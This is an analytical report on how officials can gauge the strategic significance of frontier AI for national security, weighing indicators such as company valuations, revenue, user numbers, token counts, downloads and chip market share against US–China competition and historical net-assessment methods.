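# Indicators for judging the strategic significance of frontier AI for national security

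## What an indicator of strategic significance has to show

When a more capable AI model appears, national security officials have to judge whether it changes the balance of power between their state and its rivals. Their judgement affects whether they restrict chip exports, speed up work on defences, buy the model for their own forces or do nothing. They cannot observe the balance directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities used to judge something that cannot be observed. Examples include a company's valuation, its number of users, a model's place in a public ranking, its score in a hacking test, a report of an attack and an estimate of a rival's computing power. People disagree about how much officials can infer from any of these about the balance of power.

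Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. This definition excludes much military AI. A program that identifies vehicles in drone footage, for example, may matter greatly on a battlefield without being frontier AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. It focuses on systems that plan, reason and coordinate, and sets aside image recognition and the late phase of targeting, though it notes that the boundary is blurring.

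The strategic significance of a technology is how far it changes what a state can do to other states, or prevent them from doing. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure, and they do not estimate how likely it is. In this example, the significance of AI lies entirely in what happens to the submarines, and a score on an AI test would reveal very little about that.

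A strategic advantage is a lead over a rival that a state can turn into power over outcomes the two contest. A country whose best model is six months ahead has a lead. Whether it has an advantage depends on what it can do in those six months that the rival cannot undo afterwards. (Some writers expect a lead so large that no rival could resist it, a "decisive strategic advantage".)

### From resources to an effect on a rival

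A chain of five links connects a country's AI industry to its power over a rival: the resources that go into building models, the models themselves, test results that show some of what the models can do, their use by people and institutions, and any effect of that use on the rival. The familiar indicators measure different links in this chain.

| Link | What it consists of | Indicators found there |
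|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, electricity, data, money, skilled people | Computing power, investment, company valuations |
| Models | The systems laboratories build, released or not | New releases, evidence of unreleased models, speed of research |
| Tested capability | What a model manages under test | Public leaderboards, test scores, hacking tests |
| Use | What people and institutions do with models | User numbers, revenue, market share, real attacks, military deployment |
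| Effect on a rival | A change in what the rival can do or prevent | No regular measure; damage, concessions, altered plans |

Two common labels each group indicators from different links. "Commercial measures" covers valuations, which reflect the money a company can raise, but also leaderboard rankings and user numbers, which belong to much later links. "Demonstrated offensive capability" covers both tests on simulated networks and operations against real targets. The operations are stronger evidence because someone has already used the capability.

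Another distinction, made in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, is between drivers and signals. A driver is an indicator of what causes or enables an outcome, and a signal is an indicator of progress towards it. Spending on research is a driver of better models, for instance, while patents and publications are signals that the research is making progress. A laboratory's revenue is both, since it shows that customers are using its models and pays for more chips. Drivers are further from the outcome than signals, but they tend to change earlier and give governments something to act on. A government can restrict a rival's supply of chips, for example, but has no direct way to lower the rival's test scores.

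The distance matters because every step can fail. A country may own many chips but leave them idle or divide them among weak projects, while a rival with fewer chips trains a better model by using better methods. A capable model may do badly in a test because the testers gave it too little computing power. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that a model fails at low reasoning effort become possible with enough computing power, so the score depends partly on how much the testers provide.

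The security officials interviewed worried most about the step from tested capability to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Factory owners made a similar mistake with electricity when they at first used it simply to replace the central engine. Even successful use may leave a rival no worse off if the rival fixes the weakness or has the same tool. The steps can also take place in different countries. When a laboratory publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (the learned numbers that make it work), so one country may use a model developed with another's resources.

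If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, a lead in resources would carry through to an effect on a rival about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones and the steps are surely not independent. But an indicator at the start of the chain depends on all four steps holding, while an indicator of use depends only on the last.

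In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues judged that the enormous output of American AI hardware had not yet changed the foundations of national power, because either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right methods for using them at that scale. They work at a company that sells such models, which makes their caution more credible. Their judgment concerns national power as a whole, so it does not rule out large effects in a single field such as hacking.

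### Counting forces

Defence analysts met the same difficulty long before AI. Andrew Marshall, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US government, described it in a conference paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966). Because power is relative, he found it unclear what people meant when they said American forces had become more powerful since 1960, as other countries' forces had grown as well. He argued that a useful estimate would assess how well one country's forces could deal with another's in particular contingencies, meaning specified conflicts in specified places, and he called tabulating men and weapons "an evasion of the problem".

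Marshall's standard counterexample was 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were roughly its equal in numbers and equipment. Geography and supply matter as much as totals, and a count of divisions leaves them out. He described an attempt to map how many units the United States and China could each keep supplied at different points in Asia, given the roads, railways and ports. The line at which the two were equal ran surprisingly far into the continent, even around the northern borders of India, where many people had assumed China held the upper hand.

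Marshall used the counts as inputs to an estimate that also needed a description of the opponent's forces and some method for working out how an engagement would go. He acknowledged that the methods were poor. They assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well, which is rare in war, and they treated governments as single rational minds, although decisions came out of bargaining inside large bureaucracies. He even doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is more powerful than B, and B more powerful than C, then A is more powerful than C. Anyone who ranks countries or AI models in a league table assumes this kind of transitivity.

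Counting also shaped what governments did. Marshall observed that when an opponent bought bombers, military planners tended to ask for more bombers, even where better air defences might have served them more. Matching the rival's total spared them the harder analysis. The same habit affected arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates wanted to monitor the mobilisation of ground forces. Each side tried to persuade the other. Marshall thought the West might have proposed that each side inspect whatever it feared most, but the preference for symmetrical arrangements was too strong for anyone to suggest it.

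### Gross and net resources

A later criticism, from the political scientist Michael Beckley, is that most calculations of power rest on gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), which mislead. Beckley (2018) proposes in *The Power of Nations* to subtract a country's liabilities from its assets and compare what is left. A poor country with a huge population may produce a great deal in total, but it needs most of that to feed, police and protect its own people, and can direct only the remainder at other countries. National accounts do not list these liabilities in one place, so Beckley estimates what is left by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The score is Y²/P, where Y is GDP and P is population. If two countries have equal GDP, the one with half the population scores twice as high.

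Britain and China in 1870 show the difference this makes. The figures below are the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

| | GDP (billions) | GDP per head | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100.2 | 3,190 | about 320,000 |
| China | 189.7 | 530 | about 101,000 |

China's GDP was 1.9 times Britain's, but Britain was 3.2 times as strong as China by Beckley's measure. That measure fits events better, since Britain had won two wars against China between 1839 and 1860.

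The result depends heavily on the estimates. Maddison's figures imply populations of about 31 million for Britain and 358 million for China. With those populations, Britain ranks ahead only if its income per head was more than about 3.4 times China's (the square root of the ratio between the populations). Maddison's estimates put the multiple at 6.0. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, thought China was a good deal richer, and his figures for 1860 put the multiple at 2.7, which would leave China ahead on Beckley's measure as well. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, acknowledged that Bairoch and others saw the relative standing of Asia and Western Europe very differently, and rejected their view. A refined formula does not correct doubtful data and can magnify the errors. Because Beckley's score squares GDP, a GDP estimate 20 per cent too high gives a score 44 per cent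 too high.

Neither version of the sum includes the means by which Britain reached China. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick on how steamships and quinine extended European military reach, and neither would stand out in a national total. Beckley's correction is still worth applying to AI. A national total of computing power includes the chips that companies use to answer their customers' questions, and those chips are mostly unavailable for other uses unless a government is able and willing to requisition them.

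### Five questions for any indicator

An indicator has to track the thing it is meant to measure. During the Cold War, Western analysts inferred Soviet doctrine from military journals, then used it to predict what forces Moscow would build. Marshall found that the journals did not match the record of what was built. The journals were stagnant under Stalin, when the Soviet Union began almost all of its major new weapons programmes, including atomic weapons and missiles. In the mid-1950s the journals filled with debate, but the forces barely changed. Part of the problem was that analysts read articles as personal opinions. A tank marshal who wrote against spending on rockets was probably speaking for the Tank Forces, whose budget was at stake.

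Comparing countries raises a different problem, since they may define the same term differently. One country's statistics on "AI talent" may include people whom another's leave out. The choice between totals and proportions also affects the comparison. Counting researchers per head of population favours small, well-educated countries, while counting all researchers favours large ones. The total usually matters more in a contest between two states, but the British and Chinese figures show the risk of relying on it alone.

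How long an indicator stays current depends on how fast the thing it measures changes. Most of a military budget in any year continues programmes the government chose earlier, so Marshall thought existing forces and current programmes were a fair guide to a rival's strength for about the next four or five years. Frontier AI can change much faster. A laboratory can replace its best model within months, so a careful assessment that takes a year to compile may describe a model that nobody at the frontier still uses. Resources such as data centres change more slowly, which is one reason to watch them even though they are only indirectly related to the outcome.

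Officials also need to ask who can see the indicator. Anyone can read a public leaderboard, but a laboratory's unreleased models are visible mainly to its own staff, and successful espionage may be visible only to those who carried it out. When analysts cannot observe a quantity directly, they use a proxy, something related that they can count. GAO gives the example of job advertisements as a proxy for the demand for AI skills, which is misleading when companies advertise posts they do not intend to fill. Ease of access is a poor guide to an indicator's value here, as the Soviet journals showed.

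An indicator's usefulness also depends on how easily someone with a stake in it can manipulate it. Companies want investors and customers, so they have reason to look strong. States may want to look strong to deter an attack, or weak to avoid provoking one. Some indicators are much harder to fake than others. Preparing a model for the questions on a well-known public test takes little effort, while faking a working data centre, with its power lines and cooling plant, is expensive. Incentives also change once a government attaches consequences to an indicator. If a high score on a hacking test brings export controls, a laboratory that wants to sell abroad has a reason to submit a model that scores lower.

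## Company valuations, revenue and investment

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the price used is what the most recent investor paid. If an investor pays $10 billion for new shares that make up 5 per cent of a company, the whole company is valued at $200 billion (10 ÷ 0.05), but it has received only $10 billion in new cash. The other $190 billion is the value of the existing shares at the new investor's price, and nobody has offered to buy them all. The new investor may also have better terms than other shareholders, such as a right to get money back first if the company fails. In that case, the valuation overstates what ordinary shares are worth.

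The sale of a small stake can therefore set the valuation of a whole company. By 12 November 2026 OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so investors who bought about 1.2 per cent of the company set the price for the rest. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*, cited a Reuters report that the company wanted to secure the money before its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public.

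Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange) on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion at an implied value of $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone who thinks a public price is wrong can trade against it, and people disagreed widely about this one. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Five days later they fell below $83, which an analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called "the real price discovery". They fell as low as $75.61, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. By 3 December they had reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday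 High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

Anthropic's market value rose by more than $850 billion, or nearly two-thirds, from its low to its high in nine days. Some of the buying may have come from index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they copy. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds could take up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. The importance of Anthropic's models for national security is unlikely to have risen by the same proportion in that time.

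A company's valuation also depends on which shares are counted. With the price at $96 on the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* page showed a value of $1.27 trillion. The Straits Times figures imply about 18 billion shares, which would be worth $1.73 trillion at that price. The higher total is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares people can claim but do not yet hold, for instance through employee options. An official who compared two companies using values from different websites could therefore find a gap of more than a third that came only from how the shares were counted.

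### Revenue, and the Chinese developers

Revenue is what customers paid over a given period, so a single optimistic investor cannot inflate it. Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. The filing also showed a loss of $80 billion for the half-year, but very little of that was money leaving the company. Most of the loss came from notes that Anthropic had issued and that holders could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the shares did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Excluding the increase and some other items, such as shares given to staff, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

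OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was nearing $70 billion in October 2026, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion annualises to about $46 billion. OpenAI seems to have had higher sales but a lower valuation than Anthropic, though Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, so its sales may have overtaken OpenAI's by October.

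Chinese developers are much smaller by comparison and publish less financial information. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025, according to its prospectus. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised money privately at the end of 2025. DeepSeek had no valuation through 2025 because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund and sold no shares to outsiders. By July 2026, both Moonshot and DeepSeek were seeking to go public, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

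| Company | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (private round, November 2026) | Near $70 billion a year (annualised, October 2026) |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion (offer price, November 2026) | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Zhipu | About $6.6 billion (offer price, January 2026) | About $27 million (first half of 2025) |
| Moonshot | $4.3 billion (private round, December 2025) | No public accounts |
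| DeepSeek | None through 2025 | No public accounts |

The Chinese figures are older than the American ones, and Zhipu's shares rose several-fold within weeks of its listing. But even if Moonshot's value had grown tenfold by November 2026, Anthropic would still have been worth about 35 times as much.

The capability gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. That lead can't be compared directly with a ratio of revenues, but Anthropic's growth can be used to convert it roughly. If revenue grows 14-fold in a year, as Anthropic's did, a company six to nine months behind an otherwise identical one will have between a quarter and a seventh of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 43 times Zhipu's, so a delay of that length explains only part of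 the difference.

Price may explain much of the remaining revenue gap. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed by DW, says Chinese developers charge a tenth of what American ones do. A company that is six to nine months behind and sells at a tenth of the price would have revenue roughly 40 to 70 times smaller. The inputs come from different dates, and the close fit to the actual ratio is partly luck. Still, a modest lag and low prices can together produce a huge difference in revenue, so an official who used the revenue ratio to measure technical superiority would greatly overestimate it.

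### Why watch the money at all

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) complain in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that security analysts have mostly followed technical progress and neglected how AI companies make money. They argue that this is a mistake because private firms, not government programmes, are developing frontier AI, so expected profit influences which capabilities the firms pursue and who gets them. Wang thinks that revenue pays for chips and also helps American laboratories attract many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese ones, who come for the salaries, computing power and colleagues.

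A valuation matters because it determines how much cash a company can raise by selling a given fraction of itself. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling a little over 5 per cent. If Moonshot had sold the same fraction at its December 2025 valuation, it would have raised about $230 million. The cash goes largely on computing power, for which Anthropic had signed contracts worth $630 billion by the time of its filing.

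Those contracts are also a reason to follow Beckley's advice and subtract liabilities from assets. Tully notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value, which leaves it owing about $441 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, which eventually raised $93.5 billion. Customers or new investors will have to supply the rest. The American build-up therefore depends on investor confidence to continue at its present pace, and a government that relies on the build-up has reason to monitor that confidence. Gertz and Kilcrease also warn that a single dominant provider might become too big to fail, which would make it harder for the government to impose security requirements on it.

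### What investors are not pricing

Company valuations reflect the profit investors expect, which has no fixed relation to military or intelligence value. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes a commentator who attributed the first-day swings to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be. A model that is very good at breaking into networks earns its developer little if the developer decides not to sell it. Similarly, an open-weight model may spread through a rival state's ministries and armed forces but earn its developer almost nothing.

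The main reason for tracking AI companies' finances is the link between finance and computing power, but export controls weaken that link in China. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been the obstacle. If he was right, a higher valuation would have done little for DeepSeek. Wang describes Chinese laboratories renting or smuggling the chips they need, while the Chinese government presses them to buy domestic ones that are well behind the American products.

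Many Chinese resources do not appear in any developer's valuation. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from the income of a much larger business, as Alphabet does with Google DeepMind, so neither laboratory has its own share price. In 2024 the Chinese state set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Freedom Frequency reports that China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.

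Politics depresses Chinese valuations as well. Wang counts a dozen American companies worth more than a trillion dollars and none in China, and he partly blames the Communist Party's treatment of entrepreneurs since its 2020 campaign against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Investors pay less for a company when the state can ruin its owners. But that power also lets the state direct founders' work towards its own ends, which may make their companies more useful to the Chinese military.

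American valuations probably err in the other direction. Gertz and Kilcrease point to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for instance, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Such deals can be sensible, and the data centres are real. But the same money can count first as investment in the developer and then as revenue for the supplier, so an analyst who adds up investment and revenue across the sector will count it twice.

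### Share-price falls after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, fell by 17 per cent. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best model OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek had also put the cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

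The other losses that day suggest that the fall reflected lower expected demand for chips, although officials could easily have read it as a broader judgement on the American lead. Shares in Constellation and Vistra, two American electricity companies that do not build AI models, each fell by more than 20 per cent. People who sold those shares presumably thought that if AI needed fewer chips, data centres would need less power.

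Demand for computing power kept growing after DeepSeek released its cheaper models, contrary to what investors expected when they sold Nvidia shares. This was perhaps because people used AI more as it became cheaper. Nvidia's revenue rose from $130 billion in the year to January 2025 to $216 billion the following year, and its market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. But DeepSeek's progress was real, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier since. Neither the fall in Nvidia's share price nor its recovery was therefore a good guide to the balance between the United States and China.

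In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some important tests, and DW called it the latest model "to rock financial markets". Graylin argued that K3 turns frontier models into a commodity, since most customers will not pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1 or 2 per cent. This argument is about profit margins and could be correct even if K3 had no military use. Investors who accepted it could not act on it directly, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shares at the time. They could sell shares in chipmakers, but chipmakers may do well when models are cheap, as Nvidia did after DeepSeek.

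Later events have so far gone against Graylin on margins. Anthropic's valuation after its last private round, before K3, was just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. Four months after K3, investors bought its shares at a price that implied a valuation one and a half times as high. Graylin also predicted a correction in the American AI market within three to twelve months, and one came in about four. The main American indexes ended the week of Anthropic's listing in correction territory, usually defined as 10 per cent below a recent peak, and Nvidia had its worst week since 2008.

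Chinese competition does not seem to have been the main cause. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) lists worry about the debt used to finance data centres, the election of lawmakers who oppose building them, and a scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. BNN Bloomberg adds rising interest rates. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, its shares rose nearly 30 per cent, a bigger one-day move than the one after DeepSeek's release.

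Anthropic's listing gives officials a frontier developer's share price, which they lacked in both episodes. If its shares fall after the next Chinese release while Nvidia's hold steady, investors probably expect tougher competition in selling models. If shares in chipmakers and electricity companies also fall, investors probably expect less demand for computing power. Officials would still have to test the new model to find out what it could do to a defended network.

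## User numbers and market share

User numbers come later than valuations in the chain from resources to power, because they measure actual use rather than investors' expectations. Companies usually publish weekly or monthly active users, which are, more exactly, the accounts or devices that used a product at least once in that period.

OpenAI told reporters around the start of December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It had 900 million weekly users in February. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

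ChatGPT's lead is larger than the two similar totals suggest, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once. If 100 million people use an app every day and another 300 million each open it on one random day of a 30-day month, the monthly count is 400 million but the weekly count is only 170 million (100 + 300 × 7/30).

Neither app competes in China, where the government has blocked American models, as JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes. Most figures for Chinese apps come from outside firms that track app use, and their estimates differ widely. QuestMobile put Doubao, the assistant made by TikTok's creator ByteDance, at 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). Xsignal put it at 528 million in June, according to 杜 and 罗's *AI App半年考* (2026). Part of the difference arises because Xsignal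 also counts visitors to Doubao's website. QuestMobile's ranking covers apps and excludes the assistants that phone makers build into their handsets. By September, QuestMobile's estimate for Doubao had risen to 419 million, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

| App | Users | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | More than 1.2 billion | Week, late 2026 | OpenAI |
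| Gemini app (Google) | More than 1 billion | Month, October 2026 | Alphabet |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 419 million | Month, September 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 528 million | Month, June 2026 | Xsignal |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 million | Month, first half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | Month, first half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 165 million | Month, June 2026 | Xsignal |
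| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 79 million | Month, June 2026 | Xsignal |

Adding these rows together would count many people several times. 杜 and 罗 added up the monthly users of the 13 Chinese AI apps that have more than 10 million each. They found that ByteDance and Alibaba had 74.4 per cent of the total, but warned against treating this as a market share. Their figures imply a total of about 1.37 billion users, more than the 1.28 billion that QuestMobile counts on all of China's mobile internet. QuestMobile's own total for Chinese AI apps was 499 million in May, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026).

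Companies can also raise user numbers temporarily by spending on promotions. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in cash to promote Yuanbao around the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, and by June the app had lost nearly 40 per cent of its February users. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, then fell below 200 million when its own promotion ended.

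Users who stay may use an app very little. In September the average user opened Doubao 72 times, DeepSeek 66 times and Qwen fewer than 20 times, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). QuestMobile's figures for the first half of the year show that Doubao had 2.3 times as many users as Qwen, so at the September rates it would be opened more than eight times as often. Even Doubao's users spent only about two and a quarter hours a month on it, while the average Chinese user spent 190 hours a month on the mobile internet.

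A company may turn users away because demand is high. In July 2026, Moonshot was short of computing power for its Kimi models, so it cut back some free consumer services to protect service for paying customers.

### Tokens, downloads and chips

An alternative is to count the tokens that models process. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words, and a company that runs a model can count every one. ByteDance's cloud business said in June 2026 that its Doubao models were handling more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier. Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, according to Rijo. That is about 46 trillion a day.

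ByteDance's token figure is four times Google's API figure, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much AI work each company does. Google's figure excludes use of the Gemini app, while ByteDance's appears to cover all use of the Doubao models. The amount of work done per token also varies between models. Solving a problem with a model that needs 20,000 tokens counts as ten times as much use as solving it with one that needs 2,000, although the second model is probably better.

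For open-weight models, the closest thing to a user count is downloads from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. JPMorganChase cites estimates that Chinese and American models reached parity in global downloads in 2025. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that by March 2026 Chinese models had moved ahead in cumulative downloads, and developers were uploading more new models derived from Chinese ones than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Llama, the American model family from Meta that developers once treated as the standard.

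Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since a student who deletes the file the next day counts the same as a bank that uses it to serve a million customers. Automated systems also inflate the counts by downloading the same file repeatedly. The developer usually cannot see how the model is used after the download, because it runs on someone else's machines. Users cannot download ChatGPT or Gemini, so China could lead in downloads while the United States leads in almost every other kind of use.

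Chips are easier to count than tokens, but market share still depends on the unit. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a committee of Congress, cites an estimate that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more. If the 41 per cent counts chips, it overstates the Chinese companies' share of computing power, because their chips are each much weaker. For example, if a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an imported one, Chinese chips would have provided only about 19 per cent of the computing power that Chinese buyers added that year (41/3 = 13.7, out of 13.7 + 59 = 72.7). The share of all chips in use would be different again, because older Nvidia chips are still running.

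### The case for market share

Two senior advisers in the Trump administration proposed market share as the test of who is winning the AI race. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He meant the share of the whole "stack", from chips through models to applications, and he wanted most of the world to use the American one. He suggested counting tokens as a possible way to measure this share. Axios called this an aspiration, since Chinese use is especially hard to observe.

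That June, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had said he would count it as victory if American technology made up, say, 80 per cent of global compute in five years, MeriTalk reported. He was arguing against a Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, that would have restricted exports of advanced chips to much of the world. In his view, officials wanted to restrict and control technology, while Silicon Valley understood that companies win by getting people to adopt it.

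Market share matters partly because it can sustain itself. Developers write software for the chips and platforms that most customers already have, which makes those products more attractive to the next customer. JPMorganChase notes that organisations rarely switch once they have built their AI systems on an American cloud platform. Sacks wanted American technology to become the standard that developers build for and customers stay with.

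Market share can also make other countries dependent. A government whose ministries run on foreign chips and models has to consider what would happen if the supplier stopped providing them. Sales also pay for research and take revenue away from a rival country's companies.

In *Tokenpolitik*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan regard tokens as the industrial output of the AI age and expect the country that supplies them most effectively to dominate the international system. Supplying them takes power stations, chips, data centres and applications as well as models, so the contest is over who builds this infrastructure in other countries. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, already sells governments packages that include data centres, software, training and maintenance. A buyer may accept a weaker chip if it comes in an affordable package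 from the company that built its national phone network. Jensen and Atalan want American agencies to finance and negotiate competing projects.

The main historical example is the Suez Canal. Britain opposed its construction, then bought Egypt's 44 per cent shareholding in 1875, when the canal had become essential to British trade. But Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956, and Britain failed to take it back by force. The owner of infrastructure abroad has power over the host country, but the host also has some power over the owner, because the infrastructure is on its territory. Counting the tokens supplied by an American data centre in the Gulf would not show whether the owner or the host needs the other more.

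### Selling chips to a rival

In addition to citing market share, Sacks said the United States had to out-innovate its rivals and should ideally have far more compute than China. These aims conflict when the customer is Chinese, because each advanced American chip sold to China raises the share of global compute that runs on American chips but narrows the compute gap between the two countries.

Under the 80 per cent test, a government still has some reason to make the sale. JPMorganChase reproduces figures that put China's installed data-centre capacity at 31.9 gigawatts, or 26 per cent of the world's roughly 122 gigawatts. If China used only its own technology, the American share could not exceed 74 per cent, even if every other country bought only American technology. Electrical capacity is a crude proxy because many data centres do not run AI and Chinese systems do less computing per watt,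 so China's true share is probably smaller. Even so, 80 per cent would be much easier to reach with Chinese customers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same event as Krishnan that such sales defeat their own purpose, because even older American chips can help Chinese laboratories improve models that compete with American ones around the world. Krishnan replied that Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia are not buying from Huawei, so the exports deprive Huawei of revenue and slow its progress.

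The disagreement depends partly on whether a sale by Nvidia replaces a sale by Huawei. Chan argues that China's main bottleneck is manufacturing capacity, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can get made, an imported chip adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Krishnan's reply would become stronger as Chinese factories expanded. The target is to raise annual production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) to 100,000 by 2027 or 2028.

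The Chinese government does not seem to want to buy American chips on Krishnan's terms. By September 2025 it had told its large technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Axios suggested this might mean that China had accepted his argument. When the United States later allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, China limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. American chipmakers' share of the Chinese market therefore depends on permission from both governments.

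Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to get, but that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. By Krishnan's metric, Nvidia's fall from 90 per cent of the Chinese market is a defeat, but an official who cared most about the gap in compute over the next few years could reasonably call the controls a success.

### Few users, or no control over them

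A model can be strategically significant with very few users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and JPMorganChase called Mythos the most strategically consequential AI model to date. An official tracking user numbers would have seen almost nothing and would have needed another way to notice the model. Market share is still useful as a driver of future capability, since Anthropic's paying customers helped to fund Mythos.

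Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because they can spread widely without giving their makers much control. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has praised as fast and cheap. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that another company has downloaded. According to CSIS, American companies that try Chinese models usually host them on American platforms, so the same customer counts towards China's share of models and America's share of cloud services. Krishnan's metric has no rule for combining the two shares.

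Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict access to their weights, partly because open models earn them little, though they can still sell services around a free model. CSIS cites RAND research that describes open-weight models as instruments of soft power because they influence how developers learn, which standards they follow and what they build next. JPMorganChase adds that models delivered with Chinese digital infrastructure affect how the receiving country governs its data.

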